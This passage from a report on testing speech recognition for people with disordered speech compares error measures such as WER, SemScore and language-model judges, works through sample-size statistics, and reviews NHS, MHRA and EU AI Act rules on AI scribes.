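The inference part is a model's estimate of the probability that each sentence implies the other, which should catch the "not flexible" example. The sound part compares simplified phonetic codes for the words. Phukon and colleagues, who devised the score for dysarthric speech, included the sound part because a reader can sometimes work out the right word from a wrong one that sounds like it.

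A language model used as a judge receives both transcripts with written instructions and returns a verdict. Its prompt can include the rest of the conversation, which the other measures do not normally use.

### Two errors scored by every measure

*WER is Unaware* gives two examples of how these measures can fail. In one, a doctor asks a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answers "Not throat" and then describes a feeling in the lips. The recogniser transcribed "Not throat" as "not so". Clinicians rated this error as significant because it removed the patient's denial of a closing throat, a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction.

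In one exchange, a doctor asked about nausea and vomiting, and the patient said "no, no, been feeling fine actually". The recogniser wrote "it's sitting fine", which clinicians rated as harmless.

| Measure | "Not throat" became "not so" | "Been feeling fine" became "it's sitting fine" |
|---|---|---|
| WER (lower is better) | 11.8% | 33.3% |
| CER (lower is better) | 8.8% | 25.0% |
| BERTScore (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.89 |
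| SeMaScore (higher is better) | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| SemScore formula (higher is better) | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Inference model alone (higher is better) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Language model as judge | Significant impact | No impact |
| Clinicians | Significant impact | No impact |

All 28 conventional measures in the study rated the dangerous transcript as the better one, partly because the patient's sentence was longer. The recogniser made two errors in each transcript, but the dangerous one came from a 17-word sentence and the other from a six-word sentence. One of the two errors in the dangerous transcript was a harmless extra "I".

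The clinicians and the judge also had the doctor's question for context, while the other measures compared only the patient's sentences, in which nothing marks "throat" as the crucial word. The researchers chose these examples to show the problem, so the table does not indicate how common it is.

### The clinicians' ratings in "WER is Unaware"

The full study used 298 patient utterances from 42 conversations. Half of the conversations were real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, conducted by a voice agent, and half were mock primary-care consultations. Two clinicians read the correct and machine-transcribed versions of each utterance. They judged whether the transcript alone would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition and, if so, whether the clinical impact was minimal or significant.

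They gave the same rating to 79% of the utterances. Some of that agreement would have happened by luck, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.54, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Chance agreement was high because both clinicians rated most errors as harmless. Most disagreements were about whether an error had no impact or a minimal one. The clinicians then met and agreed on a final rating for each utterance.

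The researchers compared the existing measures with these ratings using Kendall's correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. The table leaves out minus signs, which only reflect whether a high score is good or bad.

| Measure | Correlation with clinical impact |
|---|---|
| WER | 0.21 |
| SeMaScore | 0.22 |
| CER | 0.23 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 |
| SemScore formula | 0.39 |
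| Best of the 28 (a small inference model) | 0.42 |

SeMaScore and BERTScore, which are meant to capture meaning, were hardly better than WER. The inference models did best, probably because they detect contradictions and many serious errors contradict what the patient said.

The researchers excluded utterances that the recogniser had transcribed perfectly and deliberately included some with many errors, so the average WER was about 50%. Including perfect transcripts would have made every measure look better, because all of them give such transcripts a perfect score. The low correlations therefore show only how well a measure picks out the dangerous transcripts from the faulty ones.

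The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt tuned on 218 of the rated utterances. An automatic procedure tested each prompt, had the model propose improvements based on the mistakes, and kept the best versions. Its heaviest penalty was for rating a significant error as harmless. On 50 held-out utterances, the judge matched the clinicians' final rating 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.816.

Because the test had so few items, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is wide, from 82% to 96%, or two to nine mistakes in 50. One clinician's original ratings matched the final ones 94% of the time and the other's 80%. These figures somewhat overstate the clinicians' accuracy, because the two decided the final ratings together.

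The result also depends on which model is the judge. With the same prompt, kappa averaged 0.79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro over five runs, 0.64 for Grok 4, 0.46 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for a small Llama model. The prompt was tuned for Gemini, so these scores are not a fair ranking of the models. But a hospital that switched its judge to another model would have to validate it again.

Six of the ten researchers work for Ufonia, whose voice agent made the cataract calls. The company would benefit from a cheap, accepted way to show that its transcripts are safe. Both clinicians were eye specialists, although most of the utterances came from mock primary-care consultations. The team published its ratings for those consultations but cannot share the recordings of real patients.

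The judge could also underrate errors in disordered speech. Its instructions classify missing fillers such as "uh" as cosmetic, although fillers can be evidence in a psychiatric interview. The clinicians' guidelines assigned the lowest rating when the patient's actual words were unclear and the transcript did not misrepresent them. Many utterances from people with aphasia or thought disorder are unclear, so a judge trained on such ratings might rate changes to those utterances as harmless.

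### Why other studies rate the measures more highly

Phukon and colleagues found a much stronger link between SemScore and human opinion. Six people rated 100 machine transcripts from the Speech Accessibility Project for how understandable they were and how well they kept the meaning. SemScore's correlation with their ratings was 0.890, which is within the range of the raters' correlations with each other (0.78 to 0.93).

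Kendall's correlations tend to be lower than ordinary ones, but that explains only part of the gap between 0.890 and 0.39. For normally distributed data, a Kendall's correlation of 0.39 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.58.

The rest of the difference probably comes from the questions the raters were asked and the samples they rated. Phukon's raters judged whether a reader could understand the speaker, while the clinicians judged whether an error could mislead a doctor. "Not so but I can definitely feel something in the lips" is fairly understandable but still dangerous. The researchers also fitted SemScore's weights to the 100 rated pairs. They checked the score on held-out pairs, but all of the pairs came from one collection.

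Alsayegh and Masood found semantic measures less useful when they tested eight commercial services on dysarthric speech. Across all transcripts, WER and BERTScore had a rank correlation of −0.95, so BERTScore added little information beyond WER. The correlation was −0.93 for moderate dysarthria and −0.90 for severe. It was weaker for mild dysarthria, at −0.62, but most of those transcripts were perfect or nearly so, which left few differences to rank.

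A few transcripts kept some of the meaning despite having many wrong words. Of 1,857 transcripts with a WER of at least 50%, only 23 (1.2%) had a BERTScore of 70 or more out of 100. The service transcribed "She wore warm, fleecy, woolen overalls" as "She wore warm fleece overalls", with "Okay" added at the start. That transcript had a WER of 50% and a BERTScore of only 57.6, although it kept much of the meaning.

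This result does not contradict the other two studies, because Alsayegh and Masood compared the measures with each other and not with human ratings. Their transcripts ranged from perfect to worthless, and any sensible measure can tell those apart. They also counted only one kind of disagreement, where WER is high but the meaning is preserved. When a transcript drops a "not", WER is low even though the meaning is lost. BERTScore tends to miss this error too, so the two measures agree partly because they miss the same errors.

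Averaging over many recordings also makes the measures agree more closely. In the 2025 Speech Accessibility Project challenge, WER and SemScore had a correlation of −0.965 across 29 systems. Zheng and colleagues found that the two measures ranked systems differently mostly when the systems' scores were very close.

On individual sentences, though, WER and SemScore could disagree. For "how do you spell exercise", one system wrote "how do you feel exercise", with a WER of 20% and a SemScore of 42%. Another wrote "how to spell exercise", with a WER of 40% and a SemScore of 90%.

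The challenge also had an exception among whole systems. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER five points higher than version 2, but both had a SemScore of 75.9%. By this measure, the newer version's extra errors did little further damage to meaning, so a developer who looked only at WER might have rejected it for the wrong reason.

WER is adequate for choosing between recognisers that differ widely, provided the test speakers resemble the users. SemScore is more useful for comparing systems that perform similarly, or for judging whether a particular transcript is understandable. Neither reliably detects errors that could harm a patient.

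### Language models as judges

*Assessing ASR performance with meaning preservation* (Tomanek and Martín, 2024) describes an earlier judge that Google built specifically for disordered speech. The team collected 4,731 pairs of correct and faulty transcripts, and people labeled each pair for whether the meaning survived. The team then trained a language model on 80% of the pairs to answer "yes" or "no" to that question. On the test pairs, the model had a 90% chance of scoring a transcript that kept the meaning above one that did not.

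A much smaller model, with 1.8 billion parameters, reached 88%. Without further training it reached about 89% on French and Spanish recordings, although those tests covered only ten and six speakers, respectively. This judge has been tested on disordered speech, but its yes-or-no rating does not distinguish a misheard shopping list from a misheard dose. The *WER is Unaware* judge rates clinical impact, but it was developed on data from patients who were not chosen for disordered speech. Neither study shows how well a language model can rate the clinical consequences of errors in transcripts of disordered speech.

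Other tests suggest that the general approach works. In *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models*, Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of faulty French transcripts and asked which transcript in each pair was closer to the reference. The table shows how often each method agreed with human raters, first on the pairs where the raters were unanimous and then on all pairs.

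| Method | Raters unanimous | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 92% | 78% |
| Best embedding measure | 90% | 73% |
| BERTScore | 80% | 65% |
| CER | 77% | 60% |
| WER | 63% | 49% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50% | 47% |

WER did badly partly because it gave both transcripts the same score in 23% of the unanimous pairs. The best embedding measure did almost as well as the large language models at a lower cost. The smallest language model did no better than chance. Choosing the better of two transcripts is easier than deciding whether a single transcript is safe.

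*Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) compared a judge's yes-or-no verdicts on whether the meaning was the same with average human ratings. The correlation was above 0.8 on three sets of recordings, slightly higher than for the human experts.

Language-model judges are slower than other measures and can give different scores to the same transcript. *LASER* (2025), which describes a judge designed first for Hindi, reports small differences between runs, with larger ones in languages that have less training data. A developer comparing two versions of a recogniser might mistake this variation for a change in the transcripts.

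Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SITAR*, tried to keep the judgement and remove the variation. They had a language model help grade errors in advance, then trained a small model on those grades. The small model always gives the same score to the same pair of transcripts. Its scale has three levels:

- Level 0: the wording changes but the situation does not.
- Level 1: the listener understands something different, but the outcome stays the same.
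- Level 2: the outcome changes, as when "depart at fifteen" becomes "depart at fifty".

The worst error in a transcript sets the base score, and further errors can add less than a third of a point. A hundred trivial errors therefore cannot outweigh one serious one, as they always do in word error rate (WER). The small model still reproduces any misjudgements in the grades it was trained on.

### Scoring against two references

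Even a perfect measure is misleading if it uses the wrong reference. In *What Counts as an Error?* (June 2026), Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki proposed that researchers score atypical speech against both a verbatim transcript and an intended one. They reviewed papers from the main speech conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found only one that did so, Sridhar and Wu's Whisper study.

They tested 11 open recognisers on 3,430 recordings of people who stutter. These are the six with the lowest WER on the intended reference:

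| Recogniser | WER, intended | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| Nvidia Transducer | 23.8% | 3 | 28.3% | 6 |
| Nvidia Fast Conformer | 25.6% | 4 | 25.5% | 4 |
| Nvidia CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |
| Nvidia QuartzNet | 30.8% | 6 | 28.1% | 5 |

A company that wants a dictation tool would choose Canary. A speech therapist who needs to see every repetition would do better with Nvidia's CTC model, even though it makes twice as many errors as Canary against the intended reference. If both relied on a single published WER, one of them would choose the wrong model.

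The researchers attribute the difference to how the models write text. Canary and Whisper choose each word partly from the words they have already written, which helps them leave out repetitions. CTC (connectionist temporal classification) models label each slice of audio largely independently, so they are more likely to keep repeated sounds. Nvidia trained most of its models here on the same data, which supports this explanation.

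Not every model fits this pattern. Wav2Vec2, another CTC model, had a WER of 34–35% on both references. SpeechBrain's Transformer uses earlier words, as Canary does, yet it did better on the verbatim reference, with a WER of 62.1% against 72.6% on the other. A buyer should therefore test a recogniser on both references instead of inferring its transcription style from its design.

Measures of meaning still required a carefully chosen reference, and some were unreliable on these short utterances. When Whisper wrote "20 percent" for "twenty percent", SeMaScore fell to 0.63, although no meaning was lost. When it transcribed "you're a bully" as "your your bullet", BERTScore was still 0.84.

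The Speech Accessibility Project challenge scored each transcript against two references, one with disfluencies and one with them removed, and kept the better score. This avoids penalizing a system for its style, but it hides which style users will get. Whisper-large-v2's output was closer to the reference with disfluencies for 3.5% of utterances and closer to the cleaned one for 11.9%. A system that switched between styles at random could score well but suit neither a therapist nor someone dictating an email.

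### Matching the measure to the use

The best measure depends on who will act on the transcript and whether they can notice a mistake.

| Use | Reference | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Captions and dictation | Intended, unless the speaker prefers verbatim | SemScore or a judge of meaning, with WER |
| Voice commands | Intended | Share of requests carried out correctly, with errors in names and numbers |
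| Diagnosis and speech assessment | Verbatim | WER and CER, with fillers and part-words kept |
| Clinical notes | Intended, or verbatim in psychiatry | A judge with clinical instructions, applied to the patient's words alone |

Captions and dictation can tolerate small errors, because a reader can often work out the meaning and the speaker may be there to correct mistakes. SemScore suits them best, since Phukon's raters answered much the same question as a caption reader does. WER is still a useful check, especially on the length of the errors a speaker would have to fix by hand.

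For voice commands, the outcome is easier to measure than the accuracy of the text. Sasindran and colleagues made three sets of transcripts of flight enquiries, each with a WER of 27%. When the errors were minor, such as extra articles, software identified the purpose of the request 91% of the time and got 21% of the names and similar details wrong. When the errors hit keywords, it identified the purpose 81% of the time and got 59% of the details wrong. Where a full test of the assistant is impractical, *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, which counts a name or medical term as correct only if every word in it is right.

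Diagnosis needs a strict measure of whether the transcript keeps the speaker's exact words. A measure of meaning may penalise a recogniser little or not at all for tidying the speech, whereas WER against a verbatim reference counts the changes as errors. Assessing thought disorder also requires a separate check on sentence breaks, which WER ignores.

Clinical notes need several checks because no single measure covers the main dangers. An entity error rate would catch "Lorazepam" in place of "Losartan" but not a missing "not", which isn't a name. A judge with clinical instructions can catch both. Its most useful result is the number of significant errors per consultation, since an average score would hide them. The patient's words need a separate score, and the finished note needs a separate check for unsafe statements.

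## Testing a system before it is used with vulnerable people

To find out whether a speech system is safe for people with disordered speech, a developer or hospital has to test the complete system on dozens of people from each group it will serve, because hundreds of recordings from a handful of speakers reveal much less. None of the rules and official guidance described below explicitly requires such a test. NHS England comes closest by suggesting that buyers ask whether a product can handle disorders such as aphasia.

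### A test plan in six steps

1. Name the people who will speak to the system and the outcomes that would harm them.
2. Recruit speakers by condition and severity, and record them in the setting where they would use the system.
3. Run each recording through the whole system, paired with a version that removes the recognition problem, and check the final note, reply or action.
4. Report the results for each group and for the worst-served speaker.
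5. Compare them with limits for release that the team fixed before the test.
6. Decide when the system must ask again, leave a blank or hand over to a person, and test those rules too.

Testers should describe each harm as an event they can count. In a stroke clinic, an AI scribe might record that a patient denied a symptom when the patient never did. A phone agent might cancel an order while the caller is still speaking. On a psychiatric ward, a transcript might replace a delusional phrase with an ordinary one. Word error rate (WER) misses many of these events. Clinicians and people with the condition should list the harms together, because they may disagree about what matters. For example, an animal noise in a caption is clinically trivial but humiliating for the speaker.

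The same therapists should rate every recruit's severity on a single scale, since existing collections define "severe" differently. The team should also set the number of people at each level. Otherwise people with mild impairments, who are easier to recruit, will dominate the average. The test should include people with two conditions, such as aphasia and dysarthria after a stroke. It should use new recordings, because the developer may have trained the system on public recordings.

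### How many speakers a test needs

Suppose each speaker has one consultation, and the speaker counts as a failure if the note contains a harmful error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n speakers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 8 speakers, 0.05^(1/8) is 0.688, so the bound is 31%. For 60 speakers it is 4.9%. A single failure raises the bound considerably.

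| Speakers | Upper bound, no failures | Upper bound, one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 47% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

A system that performs perfectly on TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers could still fail nearly a third of similar people. A sample of eight has only a 34% chance of including anyone from the worst-served 5% of users, while a sample of 60 has a 95% chance.

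These bounds hold only if the recruits are a random sample of future users. Volunteers recruited through therapists' networks are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. The bounds also apply to each group separately, so testing six conditions at three levels of severity, with 60 people in each group, would take 1,080 speakers. That is about twice as many as the Speech Accessibility Project supplied for its 2025 competition. Most teams will have to test a few groups properly and state which groups they have not tested.

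### Why more recordings of the same people add little

Recordings from one person tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of recordings per speaker, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between speakers. ρ is 0 if the system is equally likely to fail with everyone and 1 if it always fails with some people and never with others. Dividing the number of recordings by the design effect gives the number of independent recordings that would give the same information.

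Suppose the system fails on half the recordings of one speaker in five and never fails with anyone else. The average failure rate is 10%. The variance between speakers is 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.1² = 0.04, and the total variance of a yes-or-no result with a 10% failure rate is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. So ρ is 0.04 / 0.09, or about 0.44.

| Test | Recordings | Design effect | Equivalent independent recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
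| 8 speakers, 10 recordings each | 80 | 5 | 16 |
| 8 speakers, 100 recordings each | 800 | 45 | 18 |
| 60 speakers, 2 recordings each | 120 | 1.4 | 83 |
| 60 speakers, 10 recordings each | 600 | 5 | 120 |

With eight speakers, increasing the number of recordings from 80 to 800 adds the equivalent of only about two independent recordings. The effective sample size cannot exceed 8 / 0.44 = 18, however long the sessions last. There is also a 17% chance (0.8⁸) that none of the eight speakers belongs to the fifth of people for whom the system fails, in which case all 800 recordings would show no failures.

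The true ρ depends on the system and the speakers, so testers have to estimate it from their own data. It is unlikely to be small for dysarthria, because error rates vary widely between speakers. In this example, treating the 800 recordings as independent would give a confidence interval almost seven times too narrow. Resampling whole speakers instead of single recordings avoids this mistake when there are enough speakers. Extra recordings do help to measure how well the system works for one person, so they are worth collecting from people for whom it seems to work badly.

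### Checking what the system did

Testers of voice agents rarely check whether the agent did the right thing. Negi and colleagues reviewed 91 evaluations and found that only 13 inspected the resulting records or the agent's actions. Of 21 benchmarks that test task outcomes, five used real human speech. In one developer's report they reviewed, the agent chose tools with an F1 of 82.5% but got the complete tool call exactly right only 33.0% of the time. For example, an agent may correctly choose "cancel appointment" but mishear the date and cancel the wrong appointment.

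Negi and colleagues also point out that an agent can stop talking when a user interrupts but still complete an action in the background. None of the three reports they examined measured the state of the task after an interruption. A test for people who stutter should therefore include requests with long blocks, after which the tester checks the calendar or database, where often nothing should have changed yet.

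The paired design from the noise experiment needs adapting, because a person with dysarthria cannot supply a fluent copy of the same consultation. The language model could instead write one note from the machine transcript and another from a careful human transcript of the same recording. Any consistent difference between the two notes then comes from speech recognition. This comparison does not show whether the model misinterprets disordered language that has been transcribed correctly, so clinicians also have to compare the notes with the recordings.

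Another option is to have different people speak the same script. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts, which a researcher and a junior doctor read aloud to two commercial AI scribes. People with dysarthria and matched typical speakers could read the patient's part in the same way. The method does not suit aphasia or thought disorder, because a script replaces the speaker's own language. The scripts would also need to be rougher than those in the study, which a senior physician had edited for clarity.

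Paired tests need many pairs too. If six of 60 pairs have a note that is unsafe only in the disordered version and six have one that is unsafe only in the other version, the estimated difference is zero, but the 95% upper bound on the added risk is 1.645 × √12 / 60, or about 9.5 percentage points. With 240 pairs in the same proportions, the bound would be about 4.7 points.

### Limits for release

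A team that sets its limits after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the system has already met. "No harmful failures among 60 speakers" is a natural limit, since it supports a claim that the failure rate is below 5%. However, a good system with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). A limit of at most one harmful failure among 93 speakers supports the same claim, and the same system would pass 44% of the time. Developers who are confident in their product therefore have a reason to pay for larger tests.

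A 5% limit may also be out of reach. In the noise experiment, 13.6% of notes were unsafe even with clean recordings of actors, so by that standard the scribe would be unfit for anyone. A hospital could count only the errors that remain after a clinician has reviewed the note. It could also limit how much risk disordered speech adds, for instance to five percentage points, but it would still need an absolute limit, because a scribe that was equally unsafe for everybody would add no risk for disordered speech.

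The worst result for any one speaker is a poor basis for deciding whether a system passes, because a team that tests more people will usually find a worse one. It is more useful for deciding whom the system should not serve without a human available. If the system misunderstands half of one person's requests, the team should find out whether the software could have detected this and transferred the person to a human.

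### When to ask again, leave a blank or hand over

Sending doubtful requests to a person reduces errors, but people with disordered speech may still get worse service than other users. For example, a detector might flag 80% of the requests the system has misunderstood and 10% of those it has understood, whoever is speaking. If the system misunderstands people with disordered speech more often, a larger share of their requests will be sent to a person, and a larger share will be misunderstood without being flagged.

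| Out of 100 requests | Fluent speaker | Speaker with dysarthria |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood | 5 | 30 |
| Handed to a person | 13.5 | 31 |
| Misunderstood and carried out | 1 | 6 |

The speaker with dysarthria still gets six times as many wrong actions and has to wait for a person more than twice as often. Testers should report both figures for every group, because a service that sent every call from a disabled customer to a queue would make no recognition errors but would still be inaccessible.

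Asking someone to repeat a request works only if the second attempt can go differently. If the system misunderstood 30% of requests and the attempts were independent, both would fail 9% of the time. Because dysarthric errors tend to be consistent, the true figure could be close to 30%. It is better to change the question ("Tuesday or Thursday?") or offer a keypad or screen. These rules could serve as a starting point:

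| Situation | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Silence in the middle of a request | Keep listening and take no action |
| Part of a request is unclear | Ask once, offering a choice of answers |
| The same part is still unclear | Offer another way to answer, or a person |
| The request would cancel, pay for or order something | Confirm it in speech and, where possible, on a screen |
| Doubtful audio behind a denial, dose or allergy | Leave the entry blank and link it to the recording |
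| Possible emergency, or speech that has suddenly changed | Hand over at once, with the recording |

Each rule depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, but Whisper's confidence scores, for example, are weak evidence of whether it has invented text. The test should therefore count how often a rule should have applied but did not, as well as false alarms, such as an emergency call for a woman whose speech is always slurred.

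### Consent and recording during acute illness

For some tests, people in an acute episode are the most important speakers to include and the hardest to recruit. The Mayo Clinic study of mania, for example, had to leave out patients admitted involuntarily. Someone in a manic state may also readily agree to take part and regret it later.

Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the English health service expects transparency but does not require explicit consent for using a scribe in a person's own care. A supplier that keeps the recording to test its product is using it for a different purpose, and should not assume that explicit consent is unnecessary for that use too.

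Researchers could ask people while they are well whether they would agree to be recorded during a later episode, and ask again after recovery before using the recording. This would miss people in a first episode. A hospital could also run the software on its own computers and send the supplier only the error counts, so that no audio leaves the hospital.

A person's voice and diagnosis together are sensitive data, which makes some organisations reluctant to test at all. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the European Union's AI Act, extends the legal basis for using such data to detect and correct bias. Developers and users of AI systems that are not high-risk can now rely on it, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. Technical methods for protecting privacy are less developed. Toyin and colleagues found only two papers on anonymisation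 or privacy among the 228 they reviewed on stuttered speech, and disguising a voice could alter the features being tested.

### What actors and synthetic voices can replace

Actors and synthetic voices avoid most consent problems, and they let testers plant a known error or repeat a sentence exactly. They suit an early round of testing. If an AI scribe omits a negation when an actor speaks slowly with long pauses, the developer can fix the fault before recording any patients.

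Passing a test on scripted or simulated speech is much weaker evidence than failing one. Biro and colleagues expect real patients and clinicians to vary more in language, tone and volume than the people who read their scripts. Actors would have to imitate impaired muscle control or disorganised thinking, and simulated manic patients tend to be too orderly. Tests with artificial stutters have made some speech recognisers look better than they are and others look worse, so even a failure on synthetic speech needs checking with real speakers before a team rejects a product because of it.

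### Affected people as designers and annotators

Most research involves people with speech disorders too late for them to influence what it measures. Of the papers Toyin and colleagues reviewed, 24 involved people who stutter or therapists in preparing data, seven in evaluation and three in clinical testing. Two-thirds of the therapists they surveyed gave collaboration with researchers the highest rating for importance, and therapists wanted it to start when a project is choosing its problem. Toyin and colleagues recommend involving people who stutter and therapists in recruitment, consent forms and labelling, and asking them which errors are worst and how many false alarms they would accept.

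Speakers are also the best source for a transcript of what they meant to say. A therapist can guess what a person with severe dysarthria or aphasia meant, but the speaker can correct the guess, ideally on the same day. The same applies to emotion labels. *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel et al., 2026) cites evidence that models trained on other people's judgements of emotion transfer poorly to speakers' own reports. In psychosis, the patient's account and the clinician's may differ, and annotators should keep both.

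Teleki and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that serve disabled users, warn that a product may serve people poorly even if their speech is in a collection of recordings. They favour community control over data and point to a Mozilla Data Collective scheme that lets communities charge for their data. A test panel could apply the same principle by paying its members and giving them a say in whether the product is released. Without that say, a developer could ignore members' objections and still advertise their participation.

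### The limits of clinician review

Suppliers and health services rely on clinicians to catch an AI scribe's mistakes, but the most common mistakes, omissions, are hard to notice. In the test by Biro and colleagues, 31 of 44 notes contained a total of 127 errors, 88 of which were omissions. Because the missing information isn't on the page, a clinician can notice an omission only by remembering what the patient said, which is harder after several more appointments.

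Disordered speech probably makes this worse, because a doctor who struggled to follow a patient has less to check the note against and more reason to trust it. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews says checking the notes has used up the time the scribes saved. She also describes a scribe that inferred a patient was vegetarian after the patient said she could try to eat more meat.

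According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, some tools discard sound they treat as inessential before transcribing the rest. A faint voice could be lost at that stage. A recording saved afterwards would not contain it, so testers could not use that recording to find the omission.

Testers can measure how well clinicians catch errors when they review draft notes. They could plant known errors, including omissions, and count the errors that clinicians find straight after an appointment and at the end of a clinic. If clinicians catch half of the planted omissions, the team can use that figure when setting its release limit.

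### What the rules require

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* acknowledges that speech disorders can make transcripts less accurate. Its questions for buyers include whether transcription can handle disorders such as aphasia and whether the software removes long silences. But the only bias check it tells organisations to make is that the product works for different accents. Suppliers on NHS England's register certify themselves, and NHS England does only preliminary checks for completeness.

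On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) clarified which of these tools it regulates as medical devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026) excludes software that only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters for a clinician to review, but includes software that suggests diagnoses or orders tests without review. A tool that only summarises also becomes a medical device if its maker claims that it guides diagnosis.

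The same definition covers software intended to monitor or treat disease, so an app that listens for signs of relapse in bipolar disorder should count as a device. An AI scribe that writes up a psychiatric interview usually would not, even if it edited out the signs of thought disorder. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* argues that summarising involves judging what is important, and that clinicians and hospitals will now carry more of the responsibility for errors. The case for the MHRA's position is that a clinician remains in charge of the note, but that safeguard depends on how well the clinician reviews it.

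The EU AI Act sets its main testing duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and the amending regulation has postponed those duties. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the first two dates below.

| High-risk systems | Relevant examples | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Classifying emergency calls, triaging emergency patients, recognising emotions | 2 December 2027 |
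| Regulated products covered by Annex I | AI in many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by public authorities | Emergency triage in a public hospital | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for developers to evaluate safety still do not apply. Biro and colleagues wrote incorrectly that these had been legally binding since that date.

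Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 will require developers to consider whether a system could harm children and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Article 10, as the law firm CMS summarises it, requires data that is sufficiently representative and has suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Neither article mentions a test on slurred or halting speech, but an AI system for an emergency phone line would be hard to defend under these rules without one. An ordinary AI scribe may fall outside both annexes that define high-risk systems. The European Disability Forum's *AI Act Implementation Toolkit* (2025) lists accessibility in general-purpose and minimal-risk AI among the Act's shortcomings.

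In January 2025, Biro and colleagues wrote that American health facilities had to test AI scribes themselves because there was no standard framework for evaluating them. The Americans with Disabilities Act sets no accuracy test for speech software, but it requires hospitals to communicate effectively with disabled patients. A hospital could therefore breach the Act by relying on a scribe that fails a patient.

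### Updates and monitoring after release

Test results apply only to the version of the system tested. An update can help one group and harm another, as Whisper's third version did for people who stutter and people with dysarthria. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards to secure contract rights to audit a product and address risks, including when the supplier updates its AI model.

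Those rights are most useful to a hospital that keeps its own set of recordings and tests every new version on them before switching. Because the recordings stay the same, each speaker serves as their own control. The hospital has to keep the set private, since the next test would be meaningless if the supplier had trained on it.

NHS England also tells organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. An ordinary pilot will include too few people with speech disorders to show much about how the system performs for them. At the low estimate of 170 people with dysarthria per 100,000, a pilot with 2,000 patients would include three or four. NHS England limits pilots to four months, so a hospital would have to invite people from its stroke and neurology clinics to include enough of these patients.

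Incident reports are an unreliable substitute for testing before use. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety in England, is examining AI scribes in hospitals and expects to report in summer 2027. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* notes signs that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents are not yet mature enough to identify emerging risks.

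Reports also miss people who give up. NHS England advises checking whether some patient groups hesitate to seek care because they object to AI scribes, a particular concern for people who fear surveillance. A phone service can check its records for how often callers hang up after an interruption or a second failed attempt, and compare the rates between diagnostic groups among callers who have agreed to share their diagnosis.
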